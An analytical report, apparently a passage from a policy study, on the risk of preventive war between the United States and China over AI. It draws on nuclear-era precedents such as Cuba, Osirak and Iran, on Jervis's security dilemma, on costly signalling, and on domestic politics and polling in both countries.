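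On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites and killing senior scientists and commanders. The Israeli government said Iran could soon build a bomb, while American intelligence had judged in March that Iran was not building one. The United States had been negotiating with Iran but joined the attack on 22 June, using its heaviest bombs against Fordow, an enrichment plant under a mountain. Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel. Iran also fired at an American base in Qatar after giving warning. A ceasefire began on 24 June.

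The strikes destroyed equipment and, the Pentagon estimated in July, set Iran's nuclear programme back by up to two years. They also left outsiders knowing less about what remained, because Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the agency's inspectors could no longer account for more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to near weapons grade.

By March 2026 the United States was attacking Iran again, and Iran retaliated more widely, including by striking data centres in the Gulf. Iran's limited response to the American strikes in 2025 would have badly misled any official who took it as a sign that another attack would bring little retaliation. The return to war also fits the warning that a strike gains time without settling the dispute, though the two states may have had other reasons to fight.

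### Cuba and the risks that leaders will accept

All these attackers knew that their target could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The Cuban missile crisis shows that leaders may take great risks even when their rival can retaliate this way. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to bomb the missiles and invade the island. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, knowing that a clash at sea could lead to war.

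Kennedy later put the chance of war at between one in three and one in two, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. If we treat war as ruin, a government with the square-root preferences described above would accept a one-in-three chance of it only to avoid a certain loss of about 56 out of 100 or more. Yet defence secretary Robert McNamara told colleagues that the missiles barely changed the military balance. Kennedy may have feared losing American credibility much more than he feared the missiles, or he may have believed he could step back before a clash became a nuclear war.

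Prospect theory offers another explanation, since both Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, could have seen themselves as avoiding a loss. Kennedy had publicly warned the Soviet Union in September not to put offensive missiles in Cuba, so leaving them there would have felt like a defeat. The Soviet Union was far behind the United States in long-range missiles, and Khrushchev was trying to repair his own position.

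Kennedy's caution about how to act matters as much as his willingness to take a risk. A blockade gave Khrushchev time to turn his ships around, whereas an air strike would have killed Soviet soldiers at once. American leaders did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba also had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. The crisis ended when Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

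### What carries over to two nuclear-armed AI powers

The nuclear record gives some reason to expect restraint between the United States and China. No state has openly attacked the nuclear programme of a nuclear-armed rival in peacetime, though Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor during the 1991 Gulf War. China's arsenal is also far larger now than it was in 1969, when the Soviet Union considered attacking its nuclear sites. But there are few recorded cases of a government seriously considering such an attack, too few to estimate precisely how likely one would be over AI.

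Fuhrmann and Kreps's findings suggest that the United States might be more likely to consider attacking China's programme than the reverse. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea, and the two governments still disagree about a great deal, which would make either side more likely to consider an attack. But only the United States would face an autocratic rival, which would add to its fears. These findings concern whether a state considers an attack, and the Chinese case of 1964 shows that many things can still prevent one.

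Fear of ruin may also restrain leaders less over AI than over nuclear weapons. President Johnson could let China test a bomb because he expected the United States to remain able to deter it. A leader who thinks a rival's superintelligence will remove that ability has no safe choice, because waiting could also bring ruin.

Even then, such a leader might first try something like Kennedy's blockade. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race could make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. A government that would never bomb a nuclear-armed rival's data centres might still try to cut off its chips by sea, believing it could stop before fighting began.

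## How states judge a rival's intentions

A shift in power alarms a government only if it fears how the rising state will use that power. By 1900 the United States had overtaken Britain economically and was building a large navy. A few years later British leaders were racing to outbuild the German fleet, yet they settled their disputes with Washington and brought most of their warships home from American waters. They did so partly because Germany was closer and Britain lacked the means to confront both countries, but also because they did not expect the United States to use its strength against Britain.

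In the earlier bargaining example, a government would wait even if it were certain that its rival would soon gain a decisive strategic advantage, as long as it saw only a 50% chance that the rival would exploit that advantage.

### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained how two states that want only to be safe can end up as enemies. A person who fears burglars can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone but burglars. But many of the things that make a state safer make other states less safe.

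Britain needed a navy strong enough to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a large fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German navy would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British victory at sea could bring Britain closer to Berlin. He overlooked that Britain could seize Germany's colonies and trade in any quarrel, as German leaders knew well.

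The danger is greatest when a state would lose everything by wrongly trusting its rival. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. Jervis cites the American debate over whether to rush to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Supporters thought that if the Soviets got it first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The debate over racing to superintelligence is much the same.

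Jervis then asks whether attacking is easier than defending. The answer affects arms races because it determines how much a state must spend to offset its rival's forces. Suppose one side adds 100 units of arms and the other needs 60 to restore its safety. If each later response is also 60 per cent of the one before, the additions shrink and total only 250 units. If offsetting 100 units takes 120, each addition is larger than the last. When attacking is easier, both sides also have a reason to strike first in a crisis.

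Beliefs about whether attack or defense has the advantage can matter more than the facts. In 1914, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an enormous advantage, but most European leaders expected a short war and thought whoever moved first would win. Jervis argues that if they had known how strong defense was, they would have rushed to man their own trenches, which would have threatened nobody.

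He also asks whether other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can show that it is peaceful by buying only defences, and an aggressor gives warning when it starts buying offensive weapons. Few weapons are easy to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Even forts can help an aggressor. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of central Europe would see that France could no longer come to their aid.

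Jervis combines the two conditions into four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Peaceful states arm like aggressors and may strike first, as in Europe before 1914 | States alarm one another, but all can be fairly safe, as in most of history |
| **Preparations look different** | Peaceful states can identify one another, but aggression may succeed | Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors reveal themselves |

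### Where AI fits

Jervis argues that secure nuclear deterrence has the same effect as a strong advantage for defence, because a country that attacks can expect to be destroyed. If Fearon is right that deterrence will survive AI, the United States and China can both remain fairly safe, however much they alarm each other. If AI could find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces, or if leaders wrongly believed it could, the two countries would be much closer to the situation in Europe in 1914, when leaders thought attack had the advantage.

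AI does badly on Jervis's other test. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often nearly identical. An army can use a company's logistics software to supply troops, and a network of farm drones, with small changes, could carry out reconnaissance or strikes. AI may also remove features that used to identify weapons. A warship without a crew needs no cabins, so it can look like a cargo ship.

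The commercial value of AI makes a rival's aims even harder to judge. Jervis notes that a new railway alarms a country's neighbours more if it has no commercial use, since only an army could want it. Data centres have many commercial uses, so a Chinese official who sees an American company spend tens of billions of dollars on computing power can explain it by the hope of profit, and an American official can explain Chinese spending the same way. The spending is therefore not strong evidence of hostility, but it can't reassure either official.

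Governments can make military and civilian uses of a technology easier to tell apart. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s they had put missiles in remote underground silos for protection, while their space agencies kept rockets above ground so that the rockets could carry more. Vaynman and Volpe use this example to show that policy can separate technologies that start out alike, and they suggest that governments could likewise run military AI on separate networks and hardware.

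A government could also avoid the uses of AI that would frighten a rival most. Jervis suggested that a state content with nuclear deterrence could show this by not developing ways to hunt missile submarines. But, as he recognized, a navy has to study how to find submarines to know whether its own are safe, and AI that reveals weaknesses in American submarines might also help to find Chinese ones. Protecting an AI industry is less ambiguous because, as Mueller points out in the same volume, most such protection adds little offensive power. Still, as the German forts showed, a country that feels secure at home may act more boldly abroad.

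Sarah Kreps suggests that AGI itself could ease the security dilemma. A government might use it to predict how a rival would interpret a planned move, and rivals whose forecasts broadly agreed would have fewer misunderstandings. She concedes that a state open about its AI could lose out to one that kept its AI secret. The idea would also work only if leaders trusted the forecasts, which seems doubtful when the forecasts concern an enemy's motives.

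### Whether behaviour can reveal intentions

Offensive realists think a government can never safely rely on its judgment of a rival's intentions. The best known of them, the political scientist John Mearsheimer, argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that intentions can change quickly and exist only in leaders' minds, so other governments cannot count them as they count tanks. Governments therefore prepare for the worst. Sebastian Rosato later examined the evidence that might reveal a great power's intentions, such as its ideology, stated goals and the arms it buys. He concluded that none of it is reliable, since a hostile state and a friendly one could look much the same. By this reasoning, China should ignore American promises and respond to what American AI could do.

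Charles Glaser accepts that governments can't be certain of a rival's intentions but denies that they should therefore assume the worst. In *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010), he argues that restraint may invite an attack if the rival is greedy. But if the rival is merely frightened, an arms build-up will make it more frightened and more dangerous. A government that doesn't know which kind of rival it faces has to weigh both risks, and sometimes holding back is safer.

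Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), explained that a state can reassure a rival with a costly signal, a concession that a hostile state would lose too much by imitating. Suppose China thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the United States wants only security. The United States then makes a concession that a security-seeking government would make nine times in ten and an aggressive one three times in ten. China should raise its estimate to 75 per cent. If an aggressive government would make the same concession eight times in ten, the estimate should rise only to 53 per cent.

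An aggressive government might give up a lot now if it expected AI to let it dominate the world later. It could make almost any concession that left its AI programme intact.

Kydd's main success story is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from eastern Europe, along with units trained to force river crossings. The Soviet Union would have needed these forces to invade western Europe, so a government planning an invasion would have been very unlikely to give them up.

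Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's theory against offensive realism in a laboratory experiment in which players did not know one another's motives. Costly gestures conveyed information, which counts against the claim that intentions are unknowable. But players cooperated less often than Kydd's theory predicts, and their cooperation depended on how much they trusted each other beforehand. Real governments have far more to lose, and the United States and China start with little trust.

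Even a convincing signal shows only what a government wants today, and that may change. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. New leaders may take office, or the same leaders may become more ambitious once dominance is within reach. If China is 75 per cent sure that the present American government is peaceful, but thinks a peaceful government has a one-in-five chance of turning aggressive before superintelligence arrives, it can be only 60 per cent sure that the government will be peaceful when that happens. The problem is old, since Jervis also noted that leaders cannot bind their successors. But no government has ever held the kind of power that people expect from superintelligence, so a government's past behaviour is an unusually poor guide to how it would use that power.

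Reassurance also fails if the rival really is hostile. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls that Jervis had come to think the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War.

### What leaders and intelligence agencies look at

These theories describe how governments ought to judge a rival, while Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) uses archives to examine how they have done so in practice. It covers British judgements of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American judgements of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. Leaders gave most weight to vivid evidence, especially their own impressions of the other side's leader, and to evidence that fitted their existing beliefs. Intelligence agencies concentrated on the rival's armed forces, which they had the staff and methods to measure.

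Personal impressions can be badly wrong. After first meeting Hitler in September 1938, British prime minister Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that he thought he could rely on Hitler's word. Reagan's impressions of Gorbachev were more accurate. He came to trust Gorbachev over several meetings, and in May 1988 he said that he no longer considered the Soviet Union an evil empire. By then the two men had signed a treaty to scrap a whole class of nuclear missiles, but Gorbachev did not announce his troop cuts until six months later. American intelligence agencies, which were still watching the Soviet arsenal, took longer than Reagan to change their view.

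With AI, intelligence agencies would probably count chips, data centres and power stations, but they would learn little from this about what a government intends. Such counts would also be only a rough measure of strength. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong.

Experiments suggest that the same signal can persuade one official and not another. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) found that costly signals changed how members of Israel's parliament judged another country's resolve. How much they believed the signals depended on their general outlook on foreign policy, not on their military or political experience. Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes (2025) found that groups started with higher estimates of an opponent's resolve than individuals did and changed their minds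 less in response to new information. Both experiments concerned willingness to fight, not hostility. If groups are equally slow to change their minds about a rival's hostility, a friendly gesture may do little to persuade a president's advisers.

### Taking the other side's view

*Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) tested an obvious remedy for conflict caused by misunderstanding: asking people to imagine how their own country looks to its rival. It surveyed members of the public in China and the United States and gave some of them this prompt. The prompt changed the policies they preferred, but often towards escalation. The survey also found signs of security-dilemma thinking in both countries, especially among the Chinese respondents.

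One plausible explanation is that people who already think a rival is hostile will imagine hostile thoughts when they take its point of view. An American who pictures Chinese leaders plotting to overtake the United States is unlikely to feel reassured.

Other results are mixed. *Patriotism or Pressure* (2025), a reanalysis of Chinese and US survey data focused on the South China Sea, found that taking the other side's view made people less willing to escalate. Nationalism more consistently influenced people, making them more hawkish, particularly when they thought the other side was hostile. In *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, considering a foreign leader's position made little difference to many Americans, though it did shift independents and moderate Republicans.

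The public's reactions may be a fair guide to those of the officials who decide whether to attack data centres. Kertzer (2022) compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens and found smaller differences between the two groups than political scientists usually assume.

Abbe (2026) warns American officials about the risks of relying on empathy to correct their misperceptions of China. Her monograph describes cultural differences in how Americans and Chinese people tend to perceive their surroundings and each other's point of view. An official who ignores these differences may assume that Chinese leaders reason like Americans.

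Power may make leaders feel more threatened by a rival. In experiments that *The Damocles Delusion* describes, people in China and the United States imagined leading a country whose neighbour was acquiring nuclear weapons. Those who imagined leading a powerful country felt more threatened than those who imagined leading a weak one. The American results suggest that a sense of power encourages intuitive thinking, which makes losses seem larger and the situation more urgent. This may be another reason to expect a state with an AGI monopoly to be dangerous.

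### How Washington and Beijing see each other's AI

There is little public evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence, although many Americans believe it is. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues found that China was not obviously talking or behaving as if it wanted to be first. They also did not see the secrecy and tight controls on technology that accompanied the nuclear arms race.

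Chinese policy documents mostly support the view that China is not racing to build superintelligence, though some of their wording is ambiguous. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the standard Chinese term for AGI, which can also mean general-purpose AI, a far more modest goal. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is clearer. Its main targets concern how widely people and businesses use AI, including a rate above 70 per cent by 2027 for AI agents and smart devices. That same summer Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chips, although Chinese developers were short of computing power. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would probably have bought every chip it could, unless it thought that building its own supply mattered more.

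Chinese companies sound more ambitious. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate goal, and the developer DeepSeek has long said it is pursuing AGI. American officials who believe these companies act for the state could take such statements as evidence of a national plan.

Chinese military researchers drew the same kind of conclusion about the United States from AlphaGo, according to research by Xiao (2025) that Patell and Guest quote. AlphaGo's developer, DeepMind, was American-owned but based in London. It is easier to connect AI companies to the US government now, because in 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A Chinese analyst who treats these companies' next breakthrough as a government achievement will still exaggerate how much Washington directs them, but less than analysts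 did with AlphaGo.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, concludes that the story of a race to superintelligence between the United States and China is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In 2024 Aschenbrenner's essays and a congressional commission both called for the United States to win such a race, and the White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Rendall and colleagues think some of the people who spread the story believe it, while others may exaggerate the Chinese threat. They warn that a real race could begin if Chinese leaders conclude that the United States is racing and feel they have to respond.

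In *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) surveyed nearly 500 American foreign policy and national security professionals and interviewed more than 50. They found a noticeable range of views on China, but many participants complained of "hawkflation", a pressure to sound tougher. Chinese officials who judge Washington by its public debate may therefore think it more hostile than it is.

Some of the suspicion may be justified. In APLN's *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, a former Pentagon official doubts that either government's intentions are purely defensive. A pilot study in War on the Rocks asked experts how they would view China if supposed turning points in its relations with the United States had gone differently, and their assessments of its current intentions changed little. If the experts are right, American policy has had less influence on China's aims than hawks or doves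 tend to assume.

Such settled opinions are hard to change. Mueller warns that foreign observers can nearly always find words or actions that fit their existing suspicions. He thinks racing hard would make it more difficult for the United States to reassure China, but slowing down might not change Chinese minds much.

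## How domestic politics restrains or pushes governments

A leader who believes a rival is hostile and about to pull ahead still needs support at home. Voters can punish a president for starting a war or for looking weak. Companies may want to sell to the rival or want help outcompeting it, and the officials who plan attacks have their own interests.

### Whether democracies fight preventive wars

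In September 1950 President Truman told Americans by radio that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries". In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, Schweller (1992) argued that history supported this view. Authoritarian leaders of declining powers had preferred preventive war, but no democracy had ever started one. A declining democracy accommodated a rising democracy, as Britain did the United States, but looked for allies or built up its own strength when the rising state was an autocracy.

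States hold back partly because of voters, who would have to fight and pay for a preventive war on the basis of a forecast they may not believe. Schweller quotes the British prime minister Stanley Baldwin, who said he could think of nothing more certain to lose him an election than a call to rearm against Germany. Such restraint can also be dangerous, as it was in this case, because the threat from Germany was real.

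Schweller counted only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, so his claim usually wouldn't cover a cyberattack or a raid on a data centre. He also expected public opinion in democracies to prevent attacks on strong opponents but not on weak ones. His theory therefore gives some reason to doubt that the United States would start a war with China over AI, but it is little help in predicting secret sabotage.

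Jack Levy argues in *Preventive War* that the claim that democracies never fight preventive wars is too strong. His main counterexample is Israel's 1956 attack on Egypt, which Levy and Gochal (2001) examine in *Democracy and Preventive War*. In 1955 Egypt had arranged to buy a large quantity of Soviet-designed weapons from Czechoslovakia. Israeli leaders thought another war was inevitable and at first could not get matching arms from France or the United States, so waiting seemed to mean fighting a stronger Egypt later.

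Israeli democracy did slow the decision to attack Egypt. In December 1955 the cabinet turned down a plan to seize the Straits of Tiran, and Israel attacked only the following October, with France and Britain on its side. But Guy Laron argues in *The domestic sources of Israel’s decision to launch the 1956 Sinai campaign* that domestic politics also pushed towards war, because mass immigration had caused a severe economic crisis that helped to create a coalition in favour of it. Levy himself accepts that fear of Egypt's growing strength alone was not enough to cause the war.

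The invasion of Iraq in 2003 is a clearer case of a democracy choosing preventive war in public. Three weeks before it began, Carnegie Council's *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (2003) observed that no democracy had ever debated and approved such a war so openly. Congress had authorised force by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. To win support, American leaders relied heavily on fear of an Iraqi nuclear weapon, at a time when voters were still frightened by the attacks of September 2001. Iraq was weak, so the case does not contradict Schweller's narrower claim, which concerns strong opponents. But it shows that a democratic government can persuade voters to fight over a future danger, even one that turns out not to exist.

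Levy thinks it plausible that democracies are merely less likely than other states to fight preventive wars, but even that may be too simple. In Baliga, Lucca and Sjöström's model, elected leaders risk losing office if they fail to stand up to a foreign threat. Leaders of full democracies also lose the typical voter's support if they attack a country that is not hostile. Leaders of limited democracies face only the first risk, so they have the strongest reason to be aggressive. In records of conflicts from 1816 to 2000, limited democracies were more aggressive than either full democracies or dictatorships, as the model predicts.

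The model also implies that American voters would restrain a president from attacking China's AI programme as long as they saw it as ordinary business, because an attack would look like unprovoked aggression. If they came to see the programme as a threat, doing nothing could become the greater electoral risk.

### Whom voters are willing to attack

Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks tested how voters react to a possible preventive strike in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013). They surveyed 762 British and 1,273 American adults in 2010. Each respondent read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and would have its first bomb within six months. Some read that it was a democracy and others that it was not. All then said whether they would support a strike on its nuclear sites.

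In the United States, support for a strike was about 53 per cent when the target country was not a democracy and 42 per cent when it was. In Britain, the figures were about 34 and 21 per cent. Answers to follow-up questions suggested two main reasons for the difference. Respondents thought a democracy with nuclear weapons was less threatening, and they were more likely to think attacking it would be morally wrong. Whether the country was a democracy had little effect on how costly they expected a strike to be or how likely they thought it was to succeed.

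Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2024), in *Separate but Unequal*, proposed that Americans are reluctant to attack democracies because they assume these countries are mostly white and because they are less willing to attack white countries. Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, found no evidence for either part of this explanation. When people in an earlier experiment described the imaginary country in their own words, none of the answers Tomz and Weeks coded mentioned skin colour. In Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy's own experiments, respondents were not significantly more willing to attack a mostly non-white country than a mostly white one.

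*Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* describes a large survey experiment in which Chinese people, too, were less willing to use force against democracies. If this carries over to AI, the Chinese public would be slightly more reluctant to attack the United States, but Americans would not be more reluctant to attack China. Fear of retaliation could easily matter more to both publics. China has hundreds of nuclear weapons, while the country in Tomz and Weeks's scenario did not yet have one.

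### What Americans want from the AI race

Pollsters have asked Americans much more about slowing AI or keeping ahead of China than about attacking a rival's AI programme. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) comes closer than most polls to that last subject. It surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI that differed in how deadly they were and how much control people kept. Respondents did not reject such uses outright, and those who saw AI as riskier were more supportive. They may have wanted protection from other countries' AI, though the survey can't establish that. The finding does suggest that people who fear AI may still support its use in war.

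Answers about China depend heavily on how pollsters ask the question. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 2,000 Americans rated the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"). Thirty-seven per cent chose 10, and 72 per cent chose 6 or more. Levels of concern about China becoming the leader were almost identical.

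For *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Forty-three per cent said extremely or very important, and 22 per cent said not too or not at all important. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 54 per cent gave one of the top two answers, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. Pew's scale used words instead of numbers, so it differs too much from the other survey's to show whether enthusiasm fell between the two.

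Pew found that 36 per cent of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI, while 12 per cent thought the United States was. Voters who believe their country is behind may be easier to persuade that it must race, even if officials know it is ahead.

The American public seems to consider competing with China less urgent than keeping AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, describe an Associated Press-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent too slowly.

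The most useful polls make people choose between safety and staying ahead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz 2026) reports that in an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. More Republicans supported regulation on those terms than opposed it. A Politico poll in September was less decisive. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard 2026) reports that 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind.

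Support for safety rules alone is much broader. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 per cent of Americans backed independent safety standards for AI companies. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all. Neither figure measures what voters would accept if China did not slow down too.

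Voters can also want to restrain both their own companies and China. In an earlier Change Research survey, from March 2025, majorities wanted stricter rules at home and slower AI development in China. Public opinion may therefore discourage a government from cutting safety work while encouraging it to deny China chips. Chinese leaders would have reason to welcome the safety work but resent the chip restrictions.

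### Chip makers and AI companies

Chip makers have reason to oppose some competition with China because China buys their chips. In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip there without a licence, which the company expected to cost it up to $5.5 billion. The government reversed the decision in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200, with the government taking 25 per cent of the proceeds.

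Huang argued that Chinese developers would otherwise build on Chinese chips and stop depending on American technology. The argument contributed to restraint as this report defines it, because the government gave up a way to hold its rival back. The effect on the risk of war is less clear. China has less reason to fear being left behind if it can buy good chips, but those chips also help it catch up, which could alarm Washington.

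Many Americans distrust such trade. In May 2026 American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, surveyed 1,000 people and found that 70 per cent, including majorities of both parties, thought helping China's private companies could also help its military. Nvidia's position became more awkward in November, when Huang resigned amid a scandal over alleged ties to China. Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, reports that three House committees arranged to interview him.

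AI developers more often cite competition with China as a reason for governments to help them move faster. In March 2025 OpenAI urged the White House to shield American companies from differing state laws, and warned that China would gain if American developers could not train on copyrighted material. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, launched that August with more than $100 million and argued similarly against state regulation. Rendall and colleagues note that in August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". They also cite *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, which presents technology companies as power brokers in the US-China race.

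But companies disagree about what the race requires. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for tighter chip controls, which would cost Nvidia sales. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind favoured slower development, though *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that they doubted an international agreement was feasible. A company with such doubts can sincerely want to slow down and still race, because it might gain from a rule that binds everyone but lose customers and researchers if it slows down alone.

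### Investors and opponents of data centres

Investors gain from an AI race as long as it drives sales of chips and computing power, but they would lose heavily from a war that shut down Taiwan's chip factories. They also sell shares in American companies when Chinese competitors look strong. On 27 January 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

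Markets can make a president retreat from economic conflict. In April 2025 Trump paused many of his new tariffs for 90 days after investors sold American government bonds. But he raised tariffs on China the same day, and cut them only in May, after talks. Investors may therefore discourage a government from actions that cause immediate losses, such as a blockade of Taiwan, but they can't discourage a cyberattack they don't know about.

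Opposition to data centres concerns electricity bills, water and noise more than China. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 49 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, including 31 per cent who strongly opposed them. On 3 November 2026, local voters in ten states decided 41 measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that they sided against the industry in nearly every one. Capital B, a news organisation, found only one industry victory, in Harwood, North Dakota.

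These votes can slow construction without restraining competition with China. A company that loses a vote in one town can build in another, or abroad. The Gulf states have offered land, money and energy, but the Iranian attacks showed how exposed their data centres are. If local opposition did slow American AI overall, officials might respond by trying harder to slow China's. Suppose the United States plans to double its computing power while China's grows by half. If local opposition cuts American growth to 60 per cent, the United States must hold Chinese growth to 20 per cent to keep the relative lead it expected. A government determined to keep its lead would have more reason to tighten chip controls.

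### Presidents and the officials around them

Elected leaders may hold back because they will leave office before the danger arrives. Levy points out that a leader faces the political consequences of a war fought now but can leave the consequences of waiting to a successor. Suppose attacking a rival's AI programme carries an immediate 20 per cent chance of disaster, while waiting carries a 40 per cent chance. If only a quarter of the danger from waiting falls within the president's term, the president faces a 10 per cent chance of disaster in office by waiting and has a selfish reason to do so. If AI advances so fast that three-quarters of the danger falls within the term, that chance rises to 30 per cent, and the president has a selfish reason to attack.

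An approaching election can also encourage a government to attack. In June 1981, Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin ordered a raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor about three weeks before an election. He feared that the opposition leader, Shimon Peres, would not attack if elected. Begin won narrowly. The raid was popular, but Begin had feared the reactor since before the campaign, so it is hard to say how much the election influenced his decision.

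Officials also push governments both towards and away from attack. Schweller draws on the political scientist Barry Posen's argument that military organisations tend to prefer offensive plans, which a preventive war requires. In 1950 General Orvil Anderson, who ran the US Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's nuclear sites in a week if ordered to. The Air Force suspended him. In 1964 a State Department planner's doubts helped make the case against attacking China's nuclear programme. A president who consults only the people who would carry out an attack may never hear such doubts.

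President Trump's public position on AI risk changed considerably in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press report *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. The New York Times reported the same day that he thought the country needed only a smart president to rein in AI. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*. By his government's definition, the name covers all AI. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*.

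Trump sounded less flexible on 19 November, when he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that he warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

Public pressure could explain part of the shift. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 per cent of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and his warmest words about guardrails came around the midterm elections on 3 November. But the timing is only weak evidence, since alarming incidents and advice from companies could also have moved him. His view of the competition with China changed less than his tone on safety. He rejected slowing down in September because China might gain an advantage, and in November he made guardrails conditional on China not gaining one. Chinese officials therefore had little reason to treat his change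 of tone as a promise to stop racing.

Trump cannot run for president again, and his term ends in January 2029. Voters therefore have less influence over him, although his party still has to face them. The next president may inherit whatever restraint he shows.

### Priorities and limits in Beijing

Outsiders know much less about how China's leaders decide. In public, the leaders put economic use and political control ahead of a race to superintelligence. The day before the Shenzhen meeting, Xi told business leaders that AI innovations had helped hundreds of trades and reached millions of households, according to Stan. China has practical reasons for this emphasis. Unemployment among non-students aged 16 to 24 reached 18.9 per cent in August 2025, and the government wants new industries to replace the growth it once got from property. AI could help, but it could also destroy the jobs young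 people need.

The Communist Party also has reasons to fear AI it cannot control. Rules in force since August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and services able to sway public opinion must pass a security assessment. A party that regulates what chatbots say has an obvious interest in controlling far more capable systems. But its idea of safety includes protecting its own power, so Chinese companies could follow these rules closely and still neglect other dangers.

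Chinese leaders face public opinion even without competitive elections. *Powerful Patriots* (2014), by the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss, shows how they sometimes permit nationalist protests and sometimes prevent them. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, the government let crowds besiege the American embassy. In 2001, after a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided, the government kept protesters off the streets and negotiated. The leadership can dampen popular anger when it wants a settlement, but anger it has encouraged may be harder to ignore.

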